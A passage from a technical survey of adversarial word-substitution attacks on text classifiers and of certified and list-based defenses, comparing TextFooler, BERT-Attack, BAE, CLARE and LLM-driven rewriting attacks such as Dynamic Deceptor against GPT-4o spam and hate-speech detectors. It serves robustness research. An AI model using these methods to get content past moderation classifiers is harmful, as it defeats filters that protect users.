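where $p_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ is the language model's probability for the word and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the USE similarity to the original text. The threshold $k$ ensures that the word fits the context, and $\ell$ is meant to preserve the meaning. According to Chiang and Lee, $k$ is 0.005, which leaves 42 candidates on average, and $\ell$ is 0.7. BERT-Attack and BAE take a fixed number of predictions instead, however improbable the last ones are.

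CLARE chooses the word from $\mathcal{Z}$ that most reduces the probability of the correct label. It does this for all three changes at every position, keeps the best change at each position, and applies these changes, starting with the one that has the largest effect, until the label flips. The other attacks pick a position before testing the substitutes there.

Li, Zhang and colleagues removed each threshold separately to measure its effect. With all thresholds in place, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of the AG News articles. It succeeded on 82.4% without the similarity threshold and 95.7% without the probability threshold. Removing the probability threshold also nearly doubled the perplexity of the altered texts, from 86 to 163. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and unnatural text tends to score higher. An attack's success rate therefore depends heavily on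 how strictly it filters its candidates.

| Attack | How it chooses positions | Source of candidates | Allowed changes | Use of sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Deletes each word | Up to 50 counter-fitted neighbors | Replace | Filters every candidate |
| BERT-Attack | Masks each word | BERT, word visible | Replace | Filters the finished text |
| BAE | Deletes each word | BERT, word masked | Replace, insert | Filters every candidate |
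| CLARE | Tests the best change at each position | RoBERTa, word masked | Replace, insert, merge | Filters every candidate |

### Candidates that depend on the sentence

A masked language model predicts candidates for a word from the whole sentence, so the candidates differ from one sentence to the next. In a news report about "the government's cybersecurity chief", CLARE's candidates for "cybersecurity" included "security", "surveillance", "cryptography", "intelligence" and "encryption". In a sentence about a university course, the same word would get a different set, so a defender has no single list $S(\text{cybersecurity})$ to copy from the attacker.

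TextFooler couldn't attack this word because the word has no counter-fitted vector. If a defender built a synonym list from the same vectors, all of CLARE's candidates would be outside that list.

These candidates also show that a word can fit the context without keeping the meaning. A surveillance chief and a cybersecurity chief have different jobs. In another news report, about Sprint's plan to deliver "live television" to mobile phones, CLARE replaced "live" with "cable". The new sentence is fluent and about the same subject, but it describes a different service. The correct label may well stay the same for a topic classifier, but it might change for a system that checks facts.

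In BAE, the candidates can change during the attack. BAE masks each word in the text as altered so far, so replacing one word affects BERT's predictions for the next word it masks. Jia and colleagues had removed this dependence from the genetic attack. BERT-Attack and CLARE compute their candidates from the original text, so they can reach only a fixed but large set of texts. With 48 candidates per word, ten replaceable words give $49^{10}$ combinations before filtering, or about $8 \times 10^{16}$, compared with 3.5 billion for lists of eight.

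### Success rates in 2020

Li, Ma and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. The target was a BERT classifier with 90.9% clean accuracy on IMDB and 94.2% on AG News.

| Data | Attack | Accuracy under attack (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4 | 4.4 | 454 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
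| IMDB | Genetic attack | 45.7 | 4.9 | 6,493 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 10.6 | 15.4 | 213 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| AG News | Genetic attack | 51 | 16.9 | 3,495 |

Compared with TextFooler, BERT-Attack's contextual substitutes changed accuracy by only about 20 texts in 1,000. The larger gain was in efficiency, as BERT-Attack changed fewer words and sent the classifier far fewer queries. It took 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 43 minutes for the genetic attack. The genetic attack's accuracy result for IMDB comes from only 50 reviews, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points.

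BERT-Attack's advantage depends on having enough context. In natural language inference, where the attacked sentences averaged eight words, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 4.0% and BERT-Attack only to 7.4%. Li, Ma and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of substitutes for short texts.

An attacker also needs access to the classifier they want to fool. Li, Ma and colleagues altered IMDB reviews to fool one network and then gave them to another, which still labeled between 71% and 87% of them correctly.

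BAE's results favor contextual substitutes less than its headline figures suggest. When BAE could only replace words (BAE-R), it was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets. On IMDB, it left BERT with 46% accuracy, compared with 32% for TextFooler. BAE clearly outperformed TextFooler only when it could also insert words, which reduced accuracy to 16%. But certificates for word substitution don't cover inserted words, so BAE-R is the only mode that tests the synonym lists.

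BAE-R was a stronger attack than TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons on convolutional networks and LSTMs. Garg and Ramakrishnan think BERT's predictions are less effective against a BERT classifier because the two networks started from the same weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspected the same cause when CLARE worked slightly better with RoBERTa than with BERT.

In CLARE's experiments on AG News, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of articles and changed 6.1% of the words, while BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4% and TextFooler on 56.1%. The accuracies in the table correspond to much higher success rates for BERT-Attack and TextFooler, 89% and 87%. Stricter filtering in CLARE's experiments probably explains most of this difference, since the average similarity of the altered articles was also higher there, at 0.71 instead of 0.63 for BERT-Attack and 0.69 instead of 0.57 for TextFooler. When Li, Zhang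 and colleagues restricted CLARE to replacements, its success rate was 66.7%, only about three points above BERT-Attack's, so most of CLARE's lead comes from insertions and merges.

### Large language models as source and target

Since 2020, classifiers based on large language models have become common. Many are "zero-shot", meaning that the model gets an instruction and a text but no training on labeled examples. The models in the studies below are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those.

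A large language model can also propose the substitutes. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) tested an attack that prompts the target model to replace words in its own input with synonyms. The attack succeeded on 0.3% to 3.6% of the texts against Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

Their own attack takes synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and was much more successful. It selects up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each. Commercial models often return only an answer, without probabilities, so the attack prompts the model to guess the label several times and rate its confidence in each guess from "Lowest" to "Highest". It keeps substitutions that lower the confidence in the correct label. On SST-2, a set of film-review excerpts, the attack succeeded on 20% of the texts with Llama and 18% with Mistral. In one case, changing "a refreshingly serious look at young women"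 to "a blithely serious heed at young women" switched Llama's answer from positive to negative.

The success rates on the other two datasets were higher, between 31% and 46%, but the models had been right only 60% to 66% of the time on those datasets before the attack. Many of their correct answers may have been correct by only a small margin.

We can't conclude that fixed lists produce better substitutes than language models, because the self-attack doesn't use feedback from the target to guide its choices, while the attack of Formento and colleagues does so at every step. Much of BERT-Attack's success also comes from this kind of feedback. A fair comparison would run the same search with each source of substitutes.

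Attacks on larger models also succeeded much more often when they used feedback. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on tasks such as detecting spam and hate speech. PromptAttack, an older method in which a language model swaps synonyms, adds typos or paraphrases without guidance, never succeeded on more than 1.2% of the texts. Their own attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses several language models in a loop. One explains why the target gave its answer, another writes instructions for getting around that reason, and a third rewrites the text. The loop repeats until the target answers incorrectly, for up to eight rounds. Against GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 47% to 97% of the texts, depending on the task.

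These are free rewrites, so they lie outside any perturbation set built from word lists. Some may also have changed the correct label. The success rate was highest for hate speech, and making a hateful message milder might change its correct label to "not hateful". A language model checked how similar each rewrite was to the original, but Sultana and colleagues found this check unreliable when Llama did it. In a simpler version of the attack, Llama gave high similarity scores to rewrites that had lost most of the original text.

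The 2020 attacks are still used against newer systems. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applied TextFooler and BERT-Attack to scientific papers to mislead language models that write peer reviews. BERT-Attack had the higher modification rate this time, at 13.6% compared with 7.6% for TextFooler.

Not all new attacks use contextual substitutes either. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes its substitutes from the counter-fitted vectors of 2016. The attack looks for a small group of words that, if left unchanged, usually keep the label the same, such as "great" and "character" in "shaping one great character interaction throughline". It then replaces the words in this group, and requires only the classifier's answers. Liang and colleagues found that zero-shot models, including Gemma 3 and the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, were highly vulnerable, and that Qwen was more robust after training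 on the task.

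## Does a guarantee over a list say anything about substitutes outside it?

A certificate covers every text in the perturbation set $B(x)$, no matter which attack finds it. It therefore protects against TextFooler or BERT-Attack only if the texts those attacks produce lie in $B(x)$. Checking this requires comparing the attack's candidates with the defender's lists, and some papers draw conclusions from a certificate without doing so.

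### When a certificate applies to an attack

Let $A(x)$ contain $x$ and every altered text that an attack could return, whatever answers the classifier gives along the way. If $x$ has a certificate and all of $A(x)$ lies inside $B(x)$, the attack must fail on $x$. Counting the texts that meet both conditions gives a lower limit:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\ge\; \text{share of test texts with a certificate and } A(x) \subseteq B(x).$$

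If the attacker uses only listed words and changes each word at most once, the second condition always holds, so the right-hand side equals certified accuracy. In the "best film" example, an attacker limited to the listed candidates cannot change the label.

Suppose the attacker can replace "best" with either the listed word "finest" or the unlisted word "first". We know in advance only that a successful attack on this review must use at least one unlisted word.

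A single unlisted word takes a text out of $B(x)$, so partial overlap between an attack's candidates and the list gives little assurance. BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about nine words in an average review. If each substitute independently had a 90% chance of being on the list, all nine would be on it only 39% of the time. The true chance is lower because an attack doesn't choose at random. On a certified text, every combination of listed words fails, so the search continues until it reaches unlisted ones. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, also found that attacks tend to favor words with low similarity to the original, which are the words a distance limit excludes.

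If none of the attacker's candidates is on the list, certified accuracy sets no lower limit on accuracy under attack. Suppose every review in a test set reads "best film" and the attacker's only substitute for "best" is "first". Certified accuracy is 100%, but accuracy under attack is 0% because the model misclassifies "first film". If the only substitute were "superb", the certificate would be the same, but accuracy under attack would be 100% because "superb film" keeps its label.

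BERT-Attack takes 48 predictions for each word as candidate substitutes. Most defenders list at most eight substitutes per word, so at least 40 of the 48 candidates are outside the list before filtering.

### A longer list and a different list

For nearest-neighbor lists such as those of Bouri and Saoud, raising the maximum number of neighbors or the maximum distance can only add words. A certificate for the longer list therefore also covers the shorter one, and a given classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the list grows. To defend against an attack that searches a wider neighborhood in the same vector space, a defender can raise both limits to match the attack's and accept a lower certified accuracy.

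Hauser and colleagues apply the same rule to a defense without certificates. Their method trains BERT on texts with randomly chosen neighbors and takes a vote over random variants of each new text. They write that the defense's similarity limit makes sense only if the attack's limit is the same or stricter, and they set the two limits equal in all their tests.

Widening the neighborhood doesn't help much when the candidates come from a masked language model, because the model doesn't rank words by their distance in the defender's vector space. The defender's list and the model's list can therefore be equally long and still have few words in common. A distance limit loose enough to include every candidate would also let in antonyms and a large part of the vocabulary.

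### Does SAFER's certificate cover TextFooler?

Ye and colleagues ran TextFooler on an ordinary BERT classifier, and the classifier's accuracy on IMDB fell from 91% to 20.1%. They infer that SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least its certified 87.35%, but this follows only if all of TextFooler's candidate substitutes are on SAFER's synonym lists.

Jin and colleagues report a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7 for TextFooler, but the version in the TextAttack library uses 0.5. According to a comment in the library's code, the released TextFooler program and some experiments indicate 0.5 rather than the paper's 0.7.

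| | SAFER's lists | TextFooler, as published | TextFooler, in TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Counter-fitted GloVe, processed further | Counter-fitted vectors of Mrkšić and colleagues | Counter-fitted Paragram |
| Minimum cosine similarity | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Largest angle between two words | 37° | 46° | 60° |
| Maximum number of candidates | None | 50 | 50 |

With either setting, TextFooler can use words that are too dissimilar for SAFER's lists. Matching the thresholds wouldn't fully solve this, because the word vectors differ too. After counter-fitting, Ye and colleagues applied "all-but-the-top", which removes components that most word vectors share and so changes the cosine between any two words.

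Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler against an ordinary BERT with minimum word similarities of 0.7 and 0.8, requiring a sentence similarity of at least 0.90 in both cases. Raising the minimum word similarity to 0.8 reduced the attack's success rate from 11.6% to 7.5% on AG News and from 25.2% to 11.1% on Yelp reviews. Excluding the words between 0.7 and 0.8 therefore eliminated more than half of the successes on Yelp.

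Only TextFooler's choice of candidates could invalidate SAFER's figure. Its cap of 50 candidates and its part-of-speech and sentence-similarity checks can only remove candidates, and it replaces each word at most once, so it can't swap a synonym for one of that synonym's own synonyms. A filter that rejects unlisted words would be enough to keep the figure valid, but Ye and colleagues don't mention one.

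SAFER with BERT may still have at least 87.35% accuracy under the standard TextFooler. Its training includes random substitutes from outside the synonym lists, so it may resist many unlisted words too. Ye and colleagues could have tested this by attacking the smoothed classifier, but they report an attack only on the ordinary one.

Taking the worst-case overlap $q(w)$ over TextFooler's candidates instead of the substitution list would also have given a certificate against TextFooler without retraining the network, provided that the sampling sets have equal sizes. But the sampling set of a candidate from another synonym group has no overlap with the original word's, so many reviews would probably lose their certificates.

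"Accuracy under TextFooler" also depends on which text the attack uses for its similarity check. Hauser and colleagues point out that TextFooler compares each altered text with the previous version, not the original, so a text can move further from the original with every replacement. With the cosine limit at 0.5, changing the check to use the original text lowered the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. A defender who reports accuracy under TextFooler therefore needs to specify the version and settings, just as a defender who reports a certificate needs to specify the list.

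### Why certified accuracies over different lists are not comparable

Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% on IMDB, which is 5.5 percentage points below the 79.74% that Ye and colleagues report for the same method.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Jia and colleagues tested 1,000 reviews, and Ye and colleagues tested 1,250. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, and the gap is roughly three times that.

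The reported list settings don't explain the higher certified accuracy. Ye and colleagues use a looser similarity limit, no cap of eight words and, as far as they report, no language-model filter. These differences suggest that their lists are longer, which should lower certified accuracy. Their extra processing of the vectors may have left fewer words above the limit, but they don't report how long the lists are.

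Differences in training could also explain the gap. Jia and colleagues also tried holding the box size, the weight $\kappa$ or both fixed during training instead of increasing them gradually. On their development reviews, certified accuracy ranged from 65.3% with both fixed to 74.5% with only $\kappa$ fixed. That nine-point difference arose with the same lists and network design, so a better schedule could account for the whole gap. Ye and colleagues trained the IBP networks for 60 passes through the data, whereas Jia and colleagues stopped when certified accuracy on the development reviews no longer improved.

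*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows an even larger effect of training. Xie and Alanwar used lists of up to eight counter-fitted neighbors within a distance of 0.5 to certify recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and store information from it in a fixed-size memory. In the first round of training, these networks were certified on 38.5% to 59% of the IMDB reviews. In the second, which used extra training terms and a schedule modeled on that of Jia and colleagues, one of the same network types reached about 75%. Its clean accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 62% to 68% in the first round.

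The proof procedure also affects how many reviews are certified. Xie and Alanwar applied CROWN-IBP, which combines interval limits with linear ones, to networks from the first round without changing the networks or the lists. It certified 9% to 48% of the reviews, and on every network it certified fewer than plain IBP did.

We therefore can't tell from the published figures how much of the 5.5 points is due to the lists. The lists may even have narrowed a gap that better training would have made wider. To isolate their effect, one would have to compute certificates for the same reviews on a single trained network, once with each set of lists.

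A higher certified accuracy can also come with a weaker guarantee. If every list contained only the original word, $B(x)$ would contain only $x$, and certified accuracy would equal clean accuracy. The ordinary convolutional network of Jia and colleagues would then have a certified accuracy of 89%, though its certificates would cover no substitutions. Comparisons are informative when the lists and test texts are the same, as they are within the experiments of Ye and colleagues, but the difference between the original 74.2% and SAFER's 87.35% doesn't measure progress.

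### How much do attacks depend on words outside the neighborhood?

Hauser and colleagues also ran experiments that help estimate how much contextual attacks rely on unlisted words. They trained BERT to classify AG News articles and short Yelp reviews, and attacked it on 1,000 texts from each dataset. They then repeated three of the attacks, this time also requiring each substitute to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word in a counter-fitted space. Their implementation of TextFooler already includes this requirement.

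| Attack | Source of candidates | AG News, original (%) | AG News, with limit (%) | Yelp, original (%) | Yelp, with limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 79.43 | 20.72 | 93.47 | 49.53 |
| BAE | BERT, word masked | 14.27 | 0.32 | 31.50 | 0.41 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 64.95 | 16.38 | 92.23 | 33.26 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.99 | Already applies | 90.47 | Already applies |

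The figures are success rates. BERT-Attack lost about three quarters of its successes on AG News and almost half on Yelp. BAE had almost none left, only about three articles and four reviews. PWWS, which takes its substitutes from a thesaurus, also lost most of its successes, so the mismatch with counter-fitted lists is not limited to language models.

Many words in the counter-fitted neighborhood do fool BERT, so these results do not show that it is robust to them. When Hauser and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence-similarity check, the attack succeeded on 88.8% of the articles and 91.4% of the reviews with the same limit of 0.5. A masked language model, however, proposes few of the words that fool BERT. BAE's substitutes must also keep sentence similarity above 0.936, and Hauser and colleagues attribute its collapse to the small number of words that meet all three conditions.

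The limit of 0.5 is much looser than the defenders' limits. It allows an angle of 60° between two words, compared with 37° for SAFER and about 29° for lists with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, and it doesn't cap the number of neighbors at eight. Many of the remaining successes may therefore depend on unlisted words. Filtering with the defenders' actual lists would probably lower the success rates further.

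But the limit also removes poor substitutes. In human ratings collected by Hauser and colleagues, words with a higher cosine similarity were more likely to preserve the meaning. Some of the lost successes must have come from words no defender would want on a list. The fall from 79.43% to 20.72% therefore reflects both the difference between the two sources and the removal of poor substitutes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

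These figures also don't predict what a certificate would achieve. Suppose a defender could certify every correctly classified AG News article for the whole neighborhood with a cosine of at least 0.5. BERT-Attack's success rate would not necessarily fall by 20.72 points, from 79.43% to 58.71%. It might not fall at all, because the attack could still use unlisted words on the articles where it had succeeded with listed ones. But training for the certificate might also make the classifier more robust to unlisted words, and the success rate could then fall well below 58.71%. Finding out which effect is larger would require attacking a classifier trained with the lists.

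## How do list-based defenses perform when the attacker uses other substitutes?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, attacked BERT classifiers trained with eleven different defenses. Three of these, SAFER, DNE and ASCC, rely on synonym lists that differed from the attacker's. All three still did better than an undefended classifier, even against BERT-Attack's contextual substitutes. It is less clear how much the lists contributed, because several defenses without a list did about as well.

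### The rules of the benchmark

Earlier papers had each set up their attacks differently, which made the defenses hard to compare. Li and colleagues applied the same four limits to every attack:

| Limit on the attacker | AG News (44 words on average) | IMDB (208 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sentence similarity (USE) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Candidates per word | 50 | 50 |
| Share of words changed | 30%, or about 13 words | 10%, or about 21 words |
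| Queries per text | 50 per word, or about 2,200 | 50 per word, or about 10,400 |

They chose 50 candidates because allowing more barely lowered the accuracy of an undefended classifier further. They limited the share of changed words because some attacks would otherwise replace every word in a sentence. The query limit favors greedy attacks, which replace each word at most once. The genetic attack and PSO did poorly under this limit, so the benchmark uses three greedy attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, and TextBugger, which can also misspell words. Each attack ran on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset.

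Li and colleagues do not allow defenders to use the attacker's synonym list. TextFooler and TextBugger take their synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, while the defenders take theirs from plain GloVe vectors. Li and colleagues report that 69.70% of the words in the defenders' lists occur in the attacker's vocabulary, and that for these words the attacker's lists include 73% of the defenders' synonyms. Multiplying these figures suggests that the attacker can also use about half of the defenders' synonyms.

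A certificate's protection depends on the proportion of the attacker's substitutes that are on the defender's list. This can be much smaller than the proportion of the defender's synonyms that the attacker might use. For example, if a defender lists eight synonyms for a word and four of them are among the attacker's 50 candidates, the attacker might use half of the defender's synonyms, but only 8% of the attacker's candidates are on the defender's list.

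### With and without the attacker's list

Li and colleagues also trained the three list-based defenses with the attacker's own list. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, where an undefended BERT classifier was 19.1% accurate.

| Defense | With the attacker's list (%) | With a GloVe list (%) | Share of the gain that survives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 46 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 37 |
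| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 46 |

The last column divides each defense's improvement over the undefended classifier without the attacker's list by its improvement with the list. For SAFER, the improvement is $46.6 - 19.1 = 27.5$ points with the list and $31.8 - 19.1 = 12.7$ points without it, so the share is $12.7 / 27.5$, or 46%. Each improvement has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between the three shares could be due to chance.

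The share of its gain that a defense keeps also depends on the attack. Under TextBugger, SAFER kept 55%, ASCC 65% and DNE only 25%, so 37% to 46% is not a general rate at which robustness carries over to unlisted words.

The GloVe lists are also worse because they can contain antonyms, so some of the loss may come from this rather than from the mismatch with the attacker. There was no apparent harm to clean accuracy, which was half a point to a point higher with the GloVe lists. A better test of the mismatch would give the defender a different list of equal quality, for example one from WordNet.

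### Results under BERT-Attack

BERT-Attack has no fixed list that a defender could copy. The next table compares it with TextFooler. All the list-based defenses in the table use GloVe lists. PGD-K and FreeLB train on word vectors changed slightly to raise the loss, and RanMASK hides random words in many copies of the text. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB.

| Defense | Uses a list | AG News, TextFooler (%) | AG News, BERT-Attack (%) | IMDB, TextFooler (%) | IMDB, BERT-Attack (%) |
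|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| SAFER | Yes | 31.8 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| DNE | Yes | 28.7 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | Yes | 28.2 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| PGD-K | No | 24.8 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | No | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| RanMASK | No | 37.9 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | No | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

Under BERT-Attack, SAFER is 12 points more accurate than the undefended classifier on AG News and 33 points more accurate on IMDB. Its gains under TextFooler are similar, at 13 and 29 points, so contextual substitutes were no harder for SAFER to resist than synonyms from another fixed source. On both datasets, DNE gained more under BERT-Attack than under TextFooler, while ASCC gained less.

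These gains don't seem to require a list. On AG News, FreeLB did better than all three list-based defenses under BERT-Attack, although its lead over DNE is within sampling error. On IMDB, SAFER and DNE did better than PGD-K and FreeLB, but SAFER and DNE also average their predictions over many random copies of the text. RanMASK, which averages without a list, reached 36.0%, while ASCC, which uses a list without averaging, reached only 11.0%. This suggests that averaging helped more than the lists did, but the benchmark doesn't test this directly because it doesn't include a version of SAFER without averaging.

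The defended classifiers were still far from secure. SAFER correctly labeled 91.5% of unaltered IMDB reviews, but BERT-Attack fooled it on more than half of those by changing at most a tenth of the words.

The benchmark includes no classifier trained with interval bounds. All its defenses run on BERT, where such bounds are too loose to be useful. The results therefore don't show how the certified convolutional networks of 2019 would perform under BERT-Attack.

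### Why accuracy can survive without a proof

In the "best film" example, the unlisted word "first" had the value 0.1 and turned the score negative. Suppose training with the list also raises the value of "first" to 0.4, because its vector is close to those of the listed words. "First film" then scores $0.4 + 0.1 - 0.4 = 0.1$, and the label stays positive. The certificate still doesn't cover this substitution, because "first" is still not on the list.

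Side effects of this kind are likely because a neural network computes its answer from word vectors. Training that makes the network less sensitive to changes from one listed word's vector to another's can also make it less sensitive to other changes in the same region. ASCC and DNE train on mixtures of listed words, so their training covers many points that aren't the vector of any word. The success of FreeLB, which changes the vectors without using synonyms, fits this explanation.

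Averaging over random copies can also help, because the attacker can no longer rely on one exact combination of words. When an attacker writes "first", SAFER replaces it in many copies with neighbors of "first" and also varies the other words. The attacker has to find a substitute that works in most of the copies, which is harder, though nothing guarantees that it's impossible.

The attack's own limits also protect the classifier. The attack may reach its maximum number of changed words, or its best candidates may fail the similarity check. Accuracy preserved this way could disappear under looser limits or a better search.

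### How voting hides the attacker's progress

Instead of counting SAFER's votes, Li and colleagues averaged the network's raw scores over the random copies. This choice has a large effect on accuracy under TextFooler, shown here for AG News:

| Defense | Averaged scores (%) | Votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, hiding 5% of the words | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, hiding 90% of the words | 37.9 | 47.9 |

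The voting classifiers are harder to attack because greedy attacks use the scores to measure progress. Suppose one substitution lowers the average probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.80, and a second would lower it to 0.45. An attack that uses these averages keeps the first substitution and goes on to the second. With voting, if all 100 copies still get the correct label after the first substitution, the vote is 100 to 0 before and after. The attack detects no improvement, leaves that word unchanged, and never reaches the combination that would have worked.

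RanMASK's accuracy can be misleading because it depends heavily on whether the method averages scores or counts votes. One version hides 5% of the words, or about two in an average AG News article. It was only 2.4 points more accurate than the undefended classifier when it averaged scores, but almost 50 points more accurate when it counted votes, though the underlying network was the same.

A real attacker may also see only votes, so the obstacle can arise in practice. But an attacker with a copy of the network may be able to get around it by searching with averaged scores and then submitting the resulting text to the voting classifier. For this reason, Li and colleagues recommend averaged scores for comparing defenses.

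Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated a similar effect without any voting. A classifier turns its raw scores $l_c$ into probabilities with

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)},$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. A very small $T$ moves almost all the probability to the top label without changing which label that is. On short film-review sentences, this raised the accuracy of an undefended DeBERTa classifier, a successor to BERT, from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler. When the attacker rescaled the scores before searching for substitutes, accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

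The same thing happened to ASCC. A version whose training made it extremely confident had 54.3% accuracy under TextFooler, but only 15.1% after rescaling. A defense trained with a synonym list can therefore appear robust when it has only made the attacker's search harder.

Averaging raw scores avoids this problem, but SAFER's guarantee doesn't cover it. Ye and colleagues proved the guarantee for vote shares, which range from 0 to 1. Raw scores have no such limits, so a few copies with extreme scores can change the average by any amount. The benchmark's 31.8% and 38.5% are therefore results for SAFER's training and random substitutions, not for the certified classifier.

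In the Text-CRS experiments, Zhang and colleagues certified 92.0% of AG News articles with SAFER on BERT, using synonym lists from GloVe vectors. In the benchmark, the voting version of SAFER, also with GloVe lists, kept 78.6% accuracy under TextFooler. The two classifiers differ in their details, so the 13-point gap is only a rough measure of the effect of unlisted words. But if the lists had covered all of TextFooler's substitutes, a classifier with 92.0% certified accuracy could not have fallen to 78.6%.

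### FreeLB++, a defense without a list

FreeLB trains on the worst nearby inputs it can find by moving the word vectors. If $\delta_t$ is the change after $t$ steps and $g(\delta_t)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, each step computes

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\, \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}\right).$$

The step length is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the result back whenever it gets further than $\epsilon$ from the original vectors. Earlier work typically set $\epsilon$ to a very small value, such as 0.01. FreeLB++ drops this limit and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The change starts at zero and can then be up to $t\alpha$ long after $t$ steps, so the number of steps determines how far the search can go.

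The larger region helped greatly against TextFooler. FreeLB++ kept 51.5% accuracy on AG News, more than SAFER, DNE and ASCC did even when they had TextFooler's own synonym list, the most favorable setting for list-based training. FreeLB++ also had slightly higher clean accuracy than the undefended classifier (95.1% compared with 94.5%).

Under BERT-Attack, the larger region made no clear difference on AG News. FreeLB++ kept 41.8% accuracy and the original FreeLB kept 43.9%, which is within sampling error. Li and colleagues also varied $\epsilon$ separately. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 increased FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%, but its accuracy under BERT-Attack went from 43.6% to 42.5%. PGD-K improved under both attacks, from 21.8% to 45.2% under TextFooler and from 31.5% to 45.3% under BERT-Attack. So whether a wider search region helps against contextual substitutes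 depends on the training method.

Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, FreeLB++ led SAFER by only 1.4 points, or 14 reviews, although Li and colleagues write that it beat all existing defenses "by a large margin under all attackers". FreeLB++ may also have benefited from more tuning. On AG News it used 30 steps, the number at which its accuracy under attack peaked, whereas the other defenses followed their original papers.

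Like ASCC and DNE, FreeLB++ gives no certificate, so its 51.5% is only an upper limit.

### Later tests

A few later experiments tested defenses trained with synonym lists against contextual attacks. In experiments by Raina and colleagues, ASCC had 33.6% accuracy under BAE, compared with 31.4% for the undefended DeBERTa classifier. Under TextFooler, ASCC did slightly worse than the undefended classifier, at 15.1% compared with 17.8%. A classifier trained on examples with typing errors did at least as well as ASCC under BAE, at 34.7%, so ASCC's small gain may not have come from the synonyms. Training an undefended classifier at a temperature of 200 also raised accuracy under BAE, from 32.4% to 35.8%.

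Text-RS, the noise-based defense from 2024, came closer to SAFER. It scored 38.3% under BERT-Attack, compared with SAFER's 38.5% on IMDB in the 2021 benchmark. The attack settings may differ, so the close match may be partly coincidence, but both defenses gained about 30 points.

Zhang and colleagues report much higher figures for SAFER with BERT on texts altered by the version of BAE that inserts words: 79.8% on AG News, 70.4% on Amazon reviews and 77.0% on IMDB. But BAE had altered these texts to fool an undefended classifier, and such texts often fail to fool a second network even if it has no defense, so the figures don't show how well SAFER would perform if BAE could adapt its choices to SAFER's outputs. They also concern inserted words, not substitutes.

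Bouri and Saoud put results from these two kinds of test in the same table, which lists 45.3% for FreeLB++ and 84.4% for Text-CRS on IMDB under TextFooler. The FreeLB++ figure matches the result of Li and colleagues, who attacked that defense directly. The Text-CRS figure matches the result of Zhang and colleagues for reviews made to fool an undefended classifier. The 39-point difference is therefore weak evidence of which defense is better. The table also lists 9.5% for SAFER, where the benchmark has 39.5%. This may be a copying error, since most of the other older figures agree with the benchmark after rounding.

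Recent work has done little to fill the gap. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) extended the 2021 benchmark to six datasets, including paraphrase detection and commonsense questions, but left out ASCC and DNE because these need a synonym list in advance. It used only two attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger. Wang and Lin explain this choice by saying that the standard software libraries contain no attacks from after 2020. That doesn't explain leaving out BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, which all date from 2020, and Raina and colleagues ran BAE from one of those libraries.

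*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) used TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, none of which takes its words from a masked language model. The two growth-bound papers, by Bouri and Saoud and by Bouri and colleagues, didn't test contextual attacks either, so their strong results are not evidence against the 2021 findings.

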